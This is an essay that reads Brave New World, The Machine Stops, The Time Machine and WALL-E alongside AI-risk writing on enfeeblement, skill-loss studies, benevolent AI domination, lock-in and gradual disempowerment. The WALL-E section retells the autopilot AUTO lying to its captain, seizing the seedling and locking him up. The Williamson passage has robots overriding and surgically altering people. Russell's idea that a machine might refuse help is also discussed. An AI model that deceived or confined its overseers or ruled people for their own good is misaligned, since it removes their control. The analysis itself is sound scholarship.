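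The Savage next asks whether a man lounging in a pneumatic chair with his arm round a girl has been degraded by his pleasures. "Degrade him from what position?" Mond asks. He says the man is a perfect citizen by the World State's standards, and that judging him by others is like playing one game by the rules of another. The Savage replies with a line from *Troilus and Cressida*, "value dwells not in particular will", meaning that a thing's worth does not depend on anyone's wanting it. The value claim rests on this assumption. Mond says only that this is going rather far, and neither man supports his position any further. Farrell calls the whole confrontation a standoff between two men who understand each other perfectly but are committed to different values. That is fair to this exchange, but it leaves out how much of Mond's case rests on alleged facts that the Savage cannot check.

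Finally the Savage says that he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond answers that he is "claiming the right to be unhappy", along with the right to grow old and ugly, go hungry, catch syphilis and typhoid, and live in fear of tomorrow. After a long silence the Savage claims them all. He has let Mond set the terms, though readers tend to remember this as his finest moment. A typhoid vaccine does not stop anybody from reading *King Lear*, so he could have asked for both. He also doesn't notice that wanting the right to be unhappy is different from wanting to be unhappy. A woman may want the right to leave her job without intending to leave. Mond tells the Savage he is welcome to his right, but won't let him join his friends on the islands.

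### Cyprus and Ireland

Mond bases his argument on two experiments. In the year 473 After Ford, the Controllers cleared Cyprus, settled it with 22,000 Alphas and left them to run their own farms and factories. The colonists neglected the land, went on strike and schemed for the better jobs. Within six years they were fighting a civil war. After 19,000 of them had died, the survivors unanimously asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond infers that a stable society needs castes, and he compares its population to an iceberg, with eight-ninths below the water line.

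Farrell takes the episode to suggest that war is the natural state of fully developed human beings. But the colonists were hardly in a natural state, because the State had conditioned them for Alpha work. Mond has just explained that an Alpha goes mad or starts smashing things if he has to do an Epsilon's job, and the Controllers put 22,000 Alphas on an island where somebody had to do those jobs. Mond also says that his Inventions Office is full of labour-saving plans, but he doesn't say that the colonists received any.

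The islands where Mond sends misfits also count against his conclusion that independent minds always end in civil war. He says everyone there is "too self-consciously individual" for ordinary life, and some of them evidently do serious science. By his reasoning the islands should be at war, but he describes them as enviable. Perhaps they are small or live on supplies from outside, but the novel never shows one.

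The other experiment took place in Ireland, where the Controllers once cut the working day to four hours. The workers became restless and took much more soma. Mond concludes that it would be "sheer cruelty" to give labourers more leisure. He keeps a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer, although factories could synthesise all the food. The Irish workers had presumably been conditioned in much the same way, for work and organised amusement and little else, so it is not surprising that free time troubled them. Planners who could condition people to hate flowers could presumably have conditioned them to enjoy leisure too, but Mond does not mention that anyone tried.

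The reader has only Mond's word for both results, and Mond runs the government that benefits from them. Even if he is honest within the novel, Huxley invented the results. At most, they make it plausible that people conditioned like Mond's citizens would cope badly with freedom, and they are not evidence about anyone else.

### Pearce, Bostrom and Adorno

The Savage grants that the World State's citizens are happy. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, argues that they are not, and that the novel is therefore no argument against making people happier. Mond gives this reading some support when he calls soma "a holiday from the facts", since people who really had everything they wanted would not need so many holidays. In his foreword to the 1946 edition, Huxley says that people quite often feel the need to get away from reality, "however Utopian"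 it is. But Pearce's reading doesn't refute the claim that a happy life can lack something valuable. Anyone who holds that view can imagine a World State with a better drug and more careful conditioning, where no one needs a holiday, and still think that something is missing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 that *Brave New World* shows people deliberately using technology to cripple moral and intellectual capacities, and so is the opposite of a warning against enhancing them. The hatchery supports this reading. The Director describes the multiplying of embryos as "a series of arrests of development", and a technician remarks that Epsilons do not need human intelligence. The reading fits the Alphas less well, since they aren't starved of oxygen as embryos. Still, Helmholtz, an Alpha, can't find the important thing he wants to write, because his society has left him almost nothing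 to feel strongly about.

If Bostrom is right, the novel gives very little support to the claim that comfort stunts people, because the technicians stunt the citizens first so that they will be easy to satisfy. The Epsilons, who come closest to getting everything they want, never had a chance to develop.

The Frankfurt School social theorist Theodor Adorno discussed the novel in his essay "Aldous Huxley and Utopia", which grew out of a 1942 seminar in Los Angeles. He objected that Huxley treats happiness and culture as rivals, so that a reader who dislikes the World State seems forced to defend misery. According to the Italian article *"Mirabile mondo nuovo!" Adorno e Horkheimer lettori di Huxley*, Adorno and his colleague Max Horkheimer accepted Huxley's picture of a conformist society pacified by consumption but rejected his conservative framework. They directed his criticism at the domination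 of some people by others instead of at technology and progress. Scott Peller makes a related point in *Huxley's Brave New World*, an essay collection edited by Izzo and Kirkpatrick (2008). He argues that readers notice the ready-made pleasures, while millions of people still have to do tedious, repetitive work so that the upper castes can enjoy them.

Mond's admissions support this criticism. He says that cutting lower-caste hours to three or four a day would be "perfectly simple" technically, so the seven and a half hours are a political choice. But Adorno's objection cannot show that people free of Controllers would use their plenty and leisure any better. The novel has no free and prosperous society to test this, an omission Huxley himself came to think was a mistake.

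### Huxley's second thoughts

In his 1946 foreword, Huxley writes that the story's most serious defect is that the Savage has only two choices, an insane life in the World State or a primitive one in an Indian village that is in some respects "hardly less queer and abnormal". The idea that people could choose only between insanity and lunacy had amused Huxley when he wrote the book. He writes that if he rewrote it, he would add a community of exiles from the World State, living within the borders of the reservation. It would have a decentralised economy and co-operative politics, and would use science and technology to serve people. Its members would put happiness second to "man's Final End", a mystical knowledge of God. The Savage would learn about them before he saw London.

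Farrell thinks the original impasse does more justice to the problem than any practical solution Huxley could have offered. He is probably right as far as drama goes. Huxley's community is sane because he says it is, and by ranking the Final End above happiness, it assumes what Mond denies. But without a third option, the Savage has no reply to Mond's list of diseases. If the Savage had come from a place with both medicine and poetry, he could have asked Mond why London did not have both.

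Huxley also admits that he let the Savage speak more rationally than his upbringing would justify. But Farrell cites Donald Watt's study of the manuscripts, which found that Huxley weakened two of his three rebels as he revised. Bernard was probably going to lead a revolt, but in the finished book he resents his height, boasts and grovels, and footmen have to carry him out of Mond's study. The Savage became more neurotic. Only Helmholtz kept his dignity, and he has the smallest part. The revisions leave Mond without a strong opponent, so his victory in the argument is poor evidence that he is right. They don't show that Huxley had come to agree with Mond, since he may have found flawed rebels funnier or more believable.

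### Which wants the World State found and which it made

The Controllers did not invent all of their citizens' wants. People have always wanted sex, company, health and relief from pain, and the World State supplies these in abundance. Nicol argues that each of its means of control perverts "something people really want", and Mond says that the State gives many natural impulses free play. In these cases the State satisfies preferences people already have, though it restricts some of them. It allows sex but discourages love, for example, because love makes people unpredictable.

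In Brave New World, the State replaces people's preferences about work, rank, books, nature and solitude. Its treatment of the infant Deltas shows this more plainly than anything Mond says. The infants wanted the roses and the picture books, and the nurses conditioned them not to. If the State had been trying to satisfy their existing preferences, it would have let them play. Twenty years later, the same Deltas would say they had everything they wanted, and the users of an AI that had changed their preferences might say the same.

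Mond says that after the Nine Years' War people were willing to let their rulers control even their appetites: "Anything for a quiet life." They sound like Zarathustra's crowd, who ask to become Last Men. They were less united, though. Mond also recalls that the authorities machine-gunned eight hundred people who wanted to live more simply. Even if most of the survivors did ask for a quiet life, they were choosing only for themselves, and the State has grown people to suit that choice ever since.

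## The Machine Stops: dependence and lost ability

In *The Machine Stops*, people stop doing what the Machine does for them, and after enough generations they no longer can. Most of this damage is unplanned, although the Central Committee also weakens the population deliberately by killing strong infants. In *Brave New World*, the World State stunts its citizens on purpose.

### How Vashti's world runs down

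Vashti doesn't have to remember which button does what, because she can look it up in the Book of the Machine, the instruction book, if she is cold or at a loss for a word. When she tells Kuno that she feels unwell, an apparatus drops from the ceiling, takes her temperature and squirts medicine into her mouth. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) treats the Machine as a caregiver that has replaced all the human ones. According to the Book, the duties of parents "cease at the moment of birth".

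People in the story come to dislike direct experience. When Kuno asks his mother to visit, she doesn't understand why, since she can already see him on her plate. He answers that he sees something like her in the plate, but doesn't see her. When she does travel to him by air-ship, she swerves away from a sunbeam, and she is outraged when the attendant reaches out to steady her, because people no longer touch one another. She murmurs "No ideas here" at the Caucasus and hides it behind a metal blind. Forster remarks that she might well call the visit superfluous, because the buttons, the Book and even the temperature in Kuno's room are the same as in hers.

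On the way to the air-ship, a passenger drops his copy of the Book. In his room the floor would have raised it for him, but the gangway has no such device. Instead of picking it up, he feels the muscles of his arm to find out how they have failed him. The passengers then go on board, and Vashti treads on the pages.

After Kuno's escape to the surface, the Committee abolishes respirators, which people need to go there, and hardly anyone objects. Advanced thinkers had always considered such visits foolish, and one lecturer warns his audience to "Beware of first-hand ideas!" The Committee also brings back religion, and people now pray openly to the Book, which Vashti used to kiss in private.

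Meanwhile the people who look after the Machine understand less and less of it. Its builders left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion. The better a man knows his own duties, the less he knows about his neighbour's, and by the end nobody understands the whole Machine.

Vashti complains about the sighs in her music, and a committee promises to forward the complaint. Nothing improves, and after a while she hears the sighs as part of the melody. Other people get used to mouldy artificial fruit and to the bad rhymes of the poetry machine. Only the failure of the beds alarms them, and then they learn that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. The air and light deteriorate. Finally the communication system stops, and the silence, which Vashti has never known, kills thousands of people outright.

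### Four kinds of dependence

The single decline in Forster's story combines four conditions. Vashti leaves tasks to the Machine, she has lost the skills to do them herself, nobody understands the Machine well enough to repair it, and she does not want to do without it. A person or society can have some of these conditions without the others.

Someone who owns a dishwasher can still wash a plate. She would lose the skill only after a very long time without practice, and even then it might come back. Forster's Kuno has grown up in the same kind of armchair as everyone else. He exercises until his flesh aches and he can hold his pillow at arm's length for many minutes. This prepares him to climb the shaft and, as he tells his mother, jump in the dark for a handle that may not be there. He gains strength suspiciously fast, though muscles do respond to use.

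Kuno's new muscles wouldn't help him repair the Machine. People can lose the knowledge needed for repairs without much harm as long as others in their society keep it, which is why most drivers are rarely troubled by being unable to repair a car. A society also doesn't need anyone who understands everything. Nobody understands the whole of a large city's food supply, but the city still gets fed because people who know one part can fix it and phone whoever knows the next. Forster's specialists have lost touch with one another's work and have left repairs to a single apparatus with no substitute. That lack of a substitute explains the collapse at least as well as the fact that nobody understands the whole Machine.

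At the start of the story, Vashti can ask for a respirator and a permit to visit the surface, but she doesn't want to go. Losing that wish makes the other losses harder to reverse, because someone who still has it can set about recovering the lost skills, as Kuno does. Not wanting to give something up isn't always harmful, since hardly anyone wants to do without sewers and nobody is worse off for that. But most people could explain what life without sewers would be like, whereas Vashti has no idea what she is refusing.

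### Wells's Eloi

Wells had described a similar decline fourteen years earlier in *The Time Machine*. His Time Traveller arrives in the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small, gentle people who eat fruit, play, and lose interest in him almost at once. When one of them, Weena, is drowning, the others do not try to save her. The Traveller guesses that humanity conquered every danger and then had no more use for strength or intelligence, because "security sets a premium on feebleness."

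In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, the Time Traveller first thinks that security weakened humanity. He has to revise this theory when he finds the Morlocks, who live underground, tend the machinery, clothe the Eloi, and eat them. He now thinks that the Eloi descend from a leisured class and the Morlocks from the workers who supported it. Only the leisured class had that security, but the workers degenerated too, in worse conditions, so comfort can't be the whole explanation.

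The Eloi have also inherited their weakness. Kuno can exercise to regain his strength, but no Eloi could regain his ancestors' intelligence by training. Wells allows about 800,000 years for this decline. Forster's people need far less time because much of what they have lost has to be learned, and a single generation can fail to learn it.

### Enfeeblement

AI risk researchers call the loss of abilities through reliance on machines "enfeeblement". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, did much to draw attention to it. His *Human Compatible* (2019) retells Forster's story, quotes Kuno's complaint that the Machine has "paralysed our bodies and our wills", and compares the outcome to *WALL-E*, where people have become passengers on a cruise ship that machines run for ever.

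Russell's argument is mainly about teaching. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching what civilisation needs, and until now each generation has had to learn it again. If machines can hold the knowledge and act on it, the practical reason for learning disappears, and he thinks the decline in learning would then be very hard to reverse. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which choices that are sensible for each person ruin something that everyone shares. One student may reasonably see no point in spending years on a skill that machines already have, but if all students think so, humanity loses its autonomy.

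In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell calls *The Machine Stops* "a pretty good exploration" of the problem and lists a future without purpose as a disaster alongside nuclear war and climate change. He says that in the long run people do not want to be enfeebled, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually refuses to tie a child's shoelaces. In the book he is less sure that this would be enough. Machines may refuse to help, but "we myopic, lazy humans may disagree", so he thinks the remedy has to be cultural, a movement towards autonomy and ability.

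Surveys of AI risk use "enfeeblement" more loosely. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) applies it to people who become physically or mentally weaker because of help or interference from AI, and recommends tracking abilities such as attention span, numeracy and working memory to detect any decline. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from the literature, lists people "becoming cognitively enfeebled" under loss of human agency and autonomy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a spiral in which each decision to rely on AI is reasonable but together they erode skill, confidence and judgement, and illustrates it with *WALL-E*.

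They argue that people who hand over enough decisions may lose the ability to recognise bad advice, and will then rely on the adviser even more. This spiral fits Forster's story better than it fits WALL-E. Something like it happens to Vashti when she starts to hear the Machine's sigh as music.

The man who can't pick up his Book would count as enfeebled under the ARCHES definition. Russell is more worried about a whole society that no longer knows how to run itself, and Grey and Segerie's account includes the loss of confidence in acting without AI. Evidence of one of these problems is not necessarily evidence of the others.

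### Studies of skill loss

Most of the evidence so far covers particular skills over hours or months. The best-known study of people losing a skill they already had comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors had begun using AI that points out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of such loss among clinicians.

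In the Polish study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

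However, the study wasn't randomized. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the season or some other trend may have contributed to the drop. Even if AI caused the whole drop, the study covered only one kind of visual search and didn't test whether the doctors' performance would have recovered after a few weeks without AI.

Randomised experiments give better evidence about cause, though they have mostly tested people who were learning something new. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with their books and notes. Others also had a GPT-4 chatbot, either an ordinary version or a tutoring version instructed to give hints, not answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor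 by 127 per cent. But in a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had one. The tutor group did about as well as pupils who had practised without AI.

Professionals can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and had not worked significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who let it write the code.

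Both experiments tested what people had learned about particular material soon after practising it, and neither measured general ability. A pupil who learns less algebra with a chatbot may be using the time to learn something else. None of these studies can test Russell's claim about later generations, because nobody has yet grown up with capable AI and then had to teach their own children.

The tutoring chatbot's results count against a simple version of the causal claim, since the pupils had plenty of help and did no worse. The effect seems to depend more on what the AI does for a person than on whether she has one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers this problem in workplaces. Juniors become experts by repeating narrow tasks, the same tasks firms are most likely to hand to AI first. Firms may then have people who are accountable for the results but lack the hands-on experience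 to deal with a serious failure. The paper proposes that the software assigning the work should give juniors tasks at the edge of their ability and withdraw its help as they improve. This would be somewhat less efficient, so a firm under pressure from competitors may not want it.

### Hunting, fire and judgement

Losing a skill seems to matter when it leaves people in danger or when nothing worthwhile replaces the skill. Most people today can't hunt or make fire without matches, and few mind. If losing a skill were bad in itself, this would be a misfortune for nearly everyone alive. But a few enthusiasts can still make fire and teach others, and the rest of us have learned to do things our ancestors couldn't. Vashti's contemporaries, by contrast, have replaced almost all their old skills with giving and hearing very short lectures.

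By this standard, the endoscopists' decline in skill matters chiefly because patients may need that skill when the AI is unavailable. If the AI were always available and found more adenomas than any doctor could, the lost skill might come to seem like fire-making. A doctor could still regret losing it, as someone who enjoyed hunting might, but it would be hard to call the loss a disaster.

A family that gave up its open fire for a stove could still tell whether the change was worthwhile, but people who lose the ability to judge may be unable to tell what they have given up. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) warns that people may lose critical thinking and decision-making, along with social care. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Russell for 80,000 Hours, asks how children who never had to do anything would become "sharp and informed enough to figure out what they really want AIs to do". If they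 did not, their preferences would be uninformed, and their satisfaction would be poor evidence that they were better off.

In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) thinks that the capacity to care, meaning to have things matter to us, is most at risk, and that Russell has misidentified the main danger. Caring takes skills that need practice, such as putting a vague concern into words, making commitments without guarantees, and keeping promises that others rely on. An AI that drafts every letter and always recommends the best option would remove chances to practise them.

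This helps explain why Vashti seems worse off than a man who can't light a fire. But Rousse offers no measurements of people losing the capacity to care, and grants that caring in this sense is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business too. Vashti also still cares about some things. She is passionate about ideas, and tears gather in her eyes when Kuno describes his jump, though she is also disgusted. But she can't do anything for him. Christian argues that because the Machine meets so many needs automatically, she and her son have lost the ability to support each other. Kuno minds this, and it is a loss to him whether or not his mother notices it.

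### A Machine that could mend itself

The biggest difference between Forster's Machine and a superintelligence is that the Machine fails because nobody can mend it. A superintelligence might maintain itself and design its successor better than human engineers could, and would then keep running however much people had forgotten. Readers who reject the Machine only because it breaks down would have no objection to one that kept working. Kuno objects for a different reason while the Machine is still working well, saying "it is we that are dying". Forster then makes this objection harder to assess by having nearly everyone die when the Machine breaks down.

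The warning about collapse would still apply to AI good enough to rely on but not good enough to maintain itself. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out that people with weakened judgement might also mismanage dangerous technologies they inherited. A superintelligence that could maintain itself might be able to prevent that as well.

The warning about dependence holds up better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people delegate decisions all the time while keeping the means to change the rules and take authority back. It warns that they could lose those means permanently, even as a large and prosperous population. People would need to understand the AI well enough to tell whether it was still doing what they wanted, and to overrule it if it wasn't, even if they couldn't repair it.

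In this respect the Eloi are a closer comparison than Vashti. The Morlocks' machinery works and keeps them fed and clothed, but the Morlocks eat them and they can do nothing about it. A preference-satisfying superintelligence would not have that aim, so depending on it might do people little harm as long as its aim stayed the same. But if the aim changed, or had been slightly wrong from the beginning, enfeebled people would have difficulty finding out. *WALL-E* raises the question of whether they could still take back control.

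Kuno dies believing that nobody will start the Machine again, because "Humanity has learnt its lesson". The people he met on the surface will carry on without it. He can hope for this only because the Machine has stopped, and people who depended on a machine that could repair itself would not have the same chance.

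## WALL-E: people kept safe who no longer decide

Unlike Forster's Machine, the starship Axiom in *WALL-E* still works after seven hundred years. The captain goes through his daily checks, from the reactor to the jacuzzis, and the ship's computer answers "unchanged" each time. The ship runs well without its passengers, so their lives will change only if someone takes control of it.

### Two sets of orders

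Buy n Large advertised the evacuation of Earth as a five-year holiday cruise, with an automated crew and hover chairs that made walking unnecessary. Robots would clean up the planet in the meantime. To bring people home, the ship would send out probes every year to look for plants. If a probe found one, the captain would put the plant in a detector on the main deck, and the ship would fly back by itself.

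When the cleanup failed, the company's chief executive, already wearing an oxygen vest, recorded his secret order telling the autopilots to take control of everything. He said it would be easier for everyone to stay in space than to fix the problem. But he did not cancel the probes, so for nearly seven centuries the Axiom keeps sending them to look for a sign that it is time to go home, even though its autopilot will not act on one.

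When a probe finally brings back a seedling, AUTO's assistant steals it, and AUTO tells the captain that the probe's memory is faulty. Later the captain sees the recording and argues that the plant proves the chief executive wrong. AUTO answers that this is "irrelevant", takes the seedling from him by force and locks him in his quarters.

The passengers alive in 2805 never chose this life. Their ancestors booked a five-year cruise, and one man made it permanent without telling them. The captain commands the ship in name only, and he calls the morning announcements "the one thing I get to do". When he oversleeps, he winds the artificial sun back from noon to sunrise so he can still make them.

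Apart from the order itself, hardly anything is secret. The captain gets some dirt on his hand, asks the computer what it is, and stays up half the night asking about the sea, farms and dancing. The computer answers every question. In *Brave New World*, Mond has to lock the old books in a safe, but any captain of the Axiom could apparently have learned about the Earth by asking.

### What Stanton had in mind

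Stanton has said that he needed to explain how the Earth could end up with a single robot still cleaning it, and that he was not trying to make a film about consumerism. But the production designer described the Axiom's colours to Pixar as "more consumer oriented", so the theme was in the film whether or not Stanton began with it.

Stanton has summed up the film's theme as "irrational love defeats life's programming". He thinks people fall into routines to avoid the messy part of living, which is dealing with one another, and that robots that spare people effort also spare them from making an effort with others. John and Mary, two passengers who float past each other in front of their screens, meet only after WALL-E has disturbed them both. Stanton wanted the captain to seem unchallenged rather than stupid. In an early version, the passengers were boneless blobs of jelly and the robots rose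 up against them. He dropped that version, made the passengers "big babies", and thought of their learning to stand as growing up.

So Stanton was mainly worried about people losing touch with one another, and he has said much less about who governs them. The plot still depends on who governs them, since John and Mary can fall in love under AUTO but cannot go home.

In Slate's *Fat-E* (2008), Daniel Engber objected that the film treats obesity as a counterpart of environmental collapse. The script attributes the passengers' condition to low gravity and a lifetime in chairs, which would weaken anyone, so they are no more to blame for their bodies than an Epsilon is for his mind. But when John falls out of his chair and flails on his back, the audience is supposed to laugh at him. Wells's Eloi are slim, pretty and just as helpless, and AUTO would have the same power over the passengers if they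 looked like the Eloi. Making the passengers fat makes their situation look contemptible without giving any reason to think it bad, and it is unfair to fat people, most of whom run their own lives.

### Satisfied but not in charge

The people on the Axiom are looked after by a power they can neither direct nor dismiss. Getting what they want is enough to satisfy them, but they would be in charge only if they could change what they get or who provides it.

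Suppose a retired judge has an excellent housekeeper. She eats what she likes, and she could change the menu or hire somebody else. Then her son gets legal control of her money. He keeps the housekeeper and the menu but will not let his mother change either. She is no longer in charge, but she does not notice at first, and if her tastes never change, she may never notice. People can also be in charge and dissatisfied, like voters in a badly run country.

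Young children are also looked after by people who decide for them, and few people object, because children grow out of it. The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville used this contrast in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), when he asked what kind of despotism democracies should fear. He imagined a crowd of equal people absorbed in small pleasures, each a stranger to the rest. Above them stands an "immense and tutelary power" that secures their enjoyments and is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". He writes that it would resemble a parent if it were preparing them for adulthood, but it tries to keep them children for ever. It seldom forces people to act but hinders them from acting, until the nation is a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as shepherd.

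Tocqueville did not expect this power to abolish elections. People would console themselves for having a guardian with the thought that they had chosen him. He doubted that elections would help, because people who had given up managing their own affairs would be bad at choosing who should manage them. The right to dismiss a guardian is therefore worth little to people weakened by dependence. Tocqueville's government was still vulnerable in one way that the Axiom's is not, because it relied on the people it ruled to serve as clerks and soldiers and to pay taxes.

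In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in an American town and offer their services free. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", but guarding soon takes precedence over obeying. The humanoids forbid nearly everything, because nearly everything worth doing carries some risk, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor, Sledge, had seen a war destroy his planet, so he made them immune to human interference. He tries to destroy the computer that controls them but fails, and after surgery he says he is happy. His friend Underhill quickly says the same to avoid the operation.

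The humanoids put safety ahead of the preferences people already have and alter anyone who minds, much as the World State does, though they do it later in life. AUTO alters nobody and leaves the passengers' wants alone as long as none of them wants to leave. But Underhill's answer raises a problem for any powerful guardian that asks people whether they are content, since they may say yes for fear of what it will do if they say no.

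### A kind master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many who take this possibility seriously hope to make the computers kind. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that kindness would not solve the problem.

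His argument uses Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see them. The stronger party dominates even if it never interferes, so a slave whose owner gives him no orders is still dominated. By contrast, a law that citizens can contest and overturn may restrict them without dominating them.

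Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only when this served our interests would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one, because power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it could resist it. One objection is that the AI might merely carry out what people had decided after discussion, as an executive does for a legislature. Sparrow grants that "there is something in this". But a government has to answer to its citizens because they can, as a last resort, overthrow it, and most writers on superintelligence assume that nobody could overthrow one.

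Sparrow considers an AI that is certain never to turn against people because it will never want to. He admits that this case stretches republican ideas to their limits, but holds that people would still not be free, since the AI could harm them if it wanted to. For people to be free, it would have to be unable to want to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous, because its idea of our interests might drift away from ours. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to research AI at all, though he allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become its pets.

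A defender of the kind AI can accept Pettit's definition and ask what anybody has lost. Suppose the AI reliably does what people want. If the people of a town want to run it themselves, the AI lets them, even if they run it badly. Sparrow thinks people would flatter their AI master, as dogs and cats work to please us, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction. But people who could count on the AI would have no reason to flatter it or worry. The only remaining objection is that the AI could have acted otherwise, and it is hard to see how an ability it doesn't use takes anything away from a person.

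The philosopher Thomas Simpson points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that in human society, too, everyone else acting together could always overpower any one of us. If the mere possibility of interference destroyed freedom, nobody would ever have been free. Sparrow could answer that such a coalition is very hard to form, while a superintelligence would only have to change its mind.

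The reply works well for people who don't care whether they are in charge, but less well for those who do. The retired judge may want to be able to dismiss her housekeeper, even if she never does. An AI can satisfy all her other wishes while keeping its power, but it can satisfy that one only by giving some of its power up. If she doesn't care about being in charge, she may still have lost something, provided autonomy is part of a good life whether or not a person wants it.

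The reply also depends heavily on the word "reliably". Before the seedling arrives, the passengers of the Axiom have centuries of evidence that the ship's machines do what they ask, but all of it comes from a period when nobody asked AUTO for anything it had orders to refuse. When a captain first makes such a request, AUTO locks him up.

### Ways out

The four works differ a good deal in what it takes to escape from comfortable stagnation.

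| Work | Way out | Who takes it | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Machine Stops* | The Machine breaks down | Nobody underground; the people already on the surface carry on | They die |
| *Brave New World* | Exile to an island | Misfits chosen by a Controller | They stay as they are, with fewer critics |
| *WALL-E* | The ship returns to Earth | Everyone aboard | Nobody is left behind |
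| *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* | None | Nobody; those who feel differently enter the asylum | They stay as they are |

Nietzsche's last human beings stay only because they all want to. An AI that served each person's preferences could easily offer islands like those in Brave New World, and could offer them more freely than Mond, who sends people there when it suits him. But the islanders would still depend on the AI to leave them alone, and each departure would remove someone who might have changed the minds of those who stayed.

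Quillette's *Robots, Rats and Hoverchairs* questions whether a real society like Stanton's would last seven hundred years, as his does. It cites the researcher John Calhoun's mouse colonies, which had everything they needed and bred rapidly, then stopped breeding and died out. Calhoun blamed competition among too many animals for too few social roles, so his mice are weak evidence about the Axiom, where nobody seems to be competing for anything. Collapse would in any case be a terrible way out, as Forster's story shows.

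The contented people in these works never decide together to leave. Even in *WALL-E*, the captain decides for them. When he switches on the detector, the hover chairs carry the passengers from their cabins to the main deck, some of them still asleep. They cheer him on, and the credits show them thriving on Earth, but no one asks them whether they want to go, just as the chief executive did not ask their ancestors about staying away.

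It isn't clear that the passengers would have agreed to return to Earth. When the seedling first disappears and the captain learns that the ship won't be going home after all, he is relieved. An AI that followed his preferences at that moment would have kept the ship in space. By the time the seedling turns up again, he has spent only an evening learning about the Earth, and he wants to go back even after EVE's recordings have shown him how ruined it is. This is the clearest example in the four works of a person's informed preferences differing from his initial ones.

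### Lock-in

If AUTO had destroyed the seedling and every later one, the Axiom would have been a case of lock-in, a state of society that the people living in it can no longer change. Lock-in isn't always bad, and few people would object if a society locked in the abolition of slavery. But it makes mistakes permanent, which is why people who study the worst possible futures pay so much attention to it.

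In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. He distinguishes four classes. In human extinction, nobody is left. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never reach technological maturity, roughly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. In flawed realisation, they reach it, but in a way that is dismal and cannot be put right. In subsequent ruination, they reach it with good prospects and then ruin them.

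The Axiom would probably belong under permanent stagnation, since its technology has not improved for centuries. A superintelligence that looked after people for ever would more likely produce a flawed realisation, because its technology could reach the highest possible level while the people it served stagnated. Both verdicts assume the value claim, since "desirable" and "flawed" are judgements. Mond would say that a stable world of happy people is the desirable development. Bostrom's classes help us see how much would be at stake if Mond were wrong, but they don't show that he is.

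The philosopher Toby Ord addresses this difficulty more directly in *The Precipice* (2020). He divides permanent dystopias according to who wants them. Sometimes nobody does, but people cannot co-ordinate to change the system. Sometimes a small group wants the dystopia and forces it on everyone else. Ord calls the third kind, which people in general want, a desired dystopia. His examples include a world that permanently gives up new technology and so cannot defend itself against natural catastrophes, one that never recognises some serious injustice, and one in which people replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines cannot feel.

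In all these examples people have made a mistake, and they would presumably want something else if they understood that. Comfortable stagnation can also rest on a mistake, as Vashti's contentment depends on her not knowing what the hills are like. But a society of well-informed people might also choose to stop developing, as the Epicurean did, and Ord's examples do not show that this would be a dystopia.

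### Losing influence without a takeover

AUTO appears in the portraits of all the captain's predecessors, standing a little closer in each generation. Presumably each captain left slightly more to it than the one before, which would explain why the current captain has so little to do. The secret order does not explain his lack of work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence in a similar way, without any AI seizing power or any sudden jump in what AI can do. In the paper's account, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending now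 makes up about 70 per cent. An economy like that cannot neglect people for long, because it would run out of workers and customers.

If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, people would no longer be needed, and their deliberate influence would shrink. A strike achieves nothing when the employer has a substitute. People without wages have less to spend, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. This can happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that requires human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't, and the successful firms can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have slowed them down.

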